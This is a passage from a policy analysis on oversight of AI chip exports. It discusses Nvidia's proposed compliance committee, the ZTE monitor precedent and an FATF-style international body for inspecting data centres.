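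But the committee can only be as independent as the board. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. According to Lau and colleagues, the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him by 23 November after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. The board may have had good commercial reasons, but directors who reversed such a decision within a week might find it hard to resist Huang and the White House over a large sale.

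Huang did not say to whom the compliance officer would report or whether the committee could hire its own investigators, and both matter more than the titles. The officer should be able to speak to the committee without Huang present, and only the committee should be able to dismiss the officer. Nvidia already had an internal control that worked in June 2025, when the company put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. But Nvidia reportedly kept supplying a Megaspeed subsidiary, which it says it had permission to do, and Tom's Hardware found that Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026.

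No internal body can give outsiders independent proof that Nvidia is complying, compel a reseller in Penang to open its books, or publish findings that the company's lawyers want to keep confidential. A monitor chosen by the government can do more. In 2018, after the Chinese telecoms company ZTE broke a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea, BIS made it pay $1 billion and accept a team of compliance coordinators for ten years. ZTE paid the team, but BIS selected it and received its reports. BIS could hardly impose this on Nvidia without a settlement or court order, though Nvidia could volunteer for something similar if it wanted to persuade its critics.

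### Oversight across borders

A strict regulator in one country may push business into another. If Malaysia made providers admit inspectors at a day's notice and Indonesia did not, some data centres would go to Indonesia.

Heim and colleagues suggest an organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force writes standards, and experts from other countries visit each member to judge its laws and how well it applies them. The task force puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more careful about doing business there. The United Arab Emirates spent two years on the list and came off it in 2024, after increasing its investigations and fines.

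A compute version could check whether a country knows where its large data centres are, how often it inspects them and whether it follows up on other members' warnings. It would also let regulators compare their lists, which would help them spot a customer who rents 750 chips from each of five providers in five countries.

To get countries to join, Heim and colleagues consider a "club" in which only members may buy the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could enforce that today because they control the production of those chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could hurt American chip companies and works only while those companies' products are well ahead. Governments that doubt the dangers of AI may also prefer to attract investment with loose rules, as Ireland did with low taxes, and they share fewer interests in regulating AI than in fighting organised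 crime.

Sharing customer records would also be contentious. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because American authorities could access it too easily. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the government of the customer's country, which would pass on an agreed part of the information. That seems workable between the United States and Germany, but it would be useless for a customer in Shanghai if the Chinese government did not want to tell the American government what the company was doing.

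Some of the groundwork exists. BIS says that recent American trade agreements commit several countries to align their export controls with its own and to coordinate on enforcement. The *Pax Silica Declaration* affirms its signatories' shared commitment to economic security and the importance of reliable supply chains for AI. But these general commitments do not let another country's experts examine a data centre or read an inspector's files.

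An international body could also examine the American regulator, which no foreign government can do now. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who really owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. The task force raised the rating in 2024, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting.
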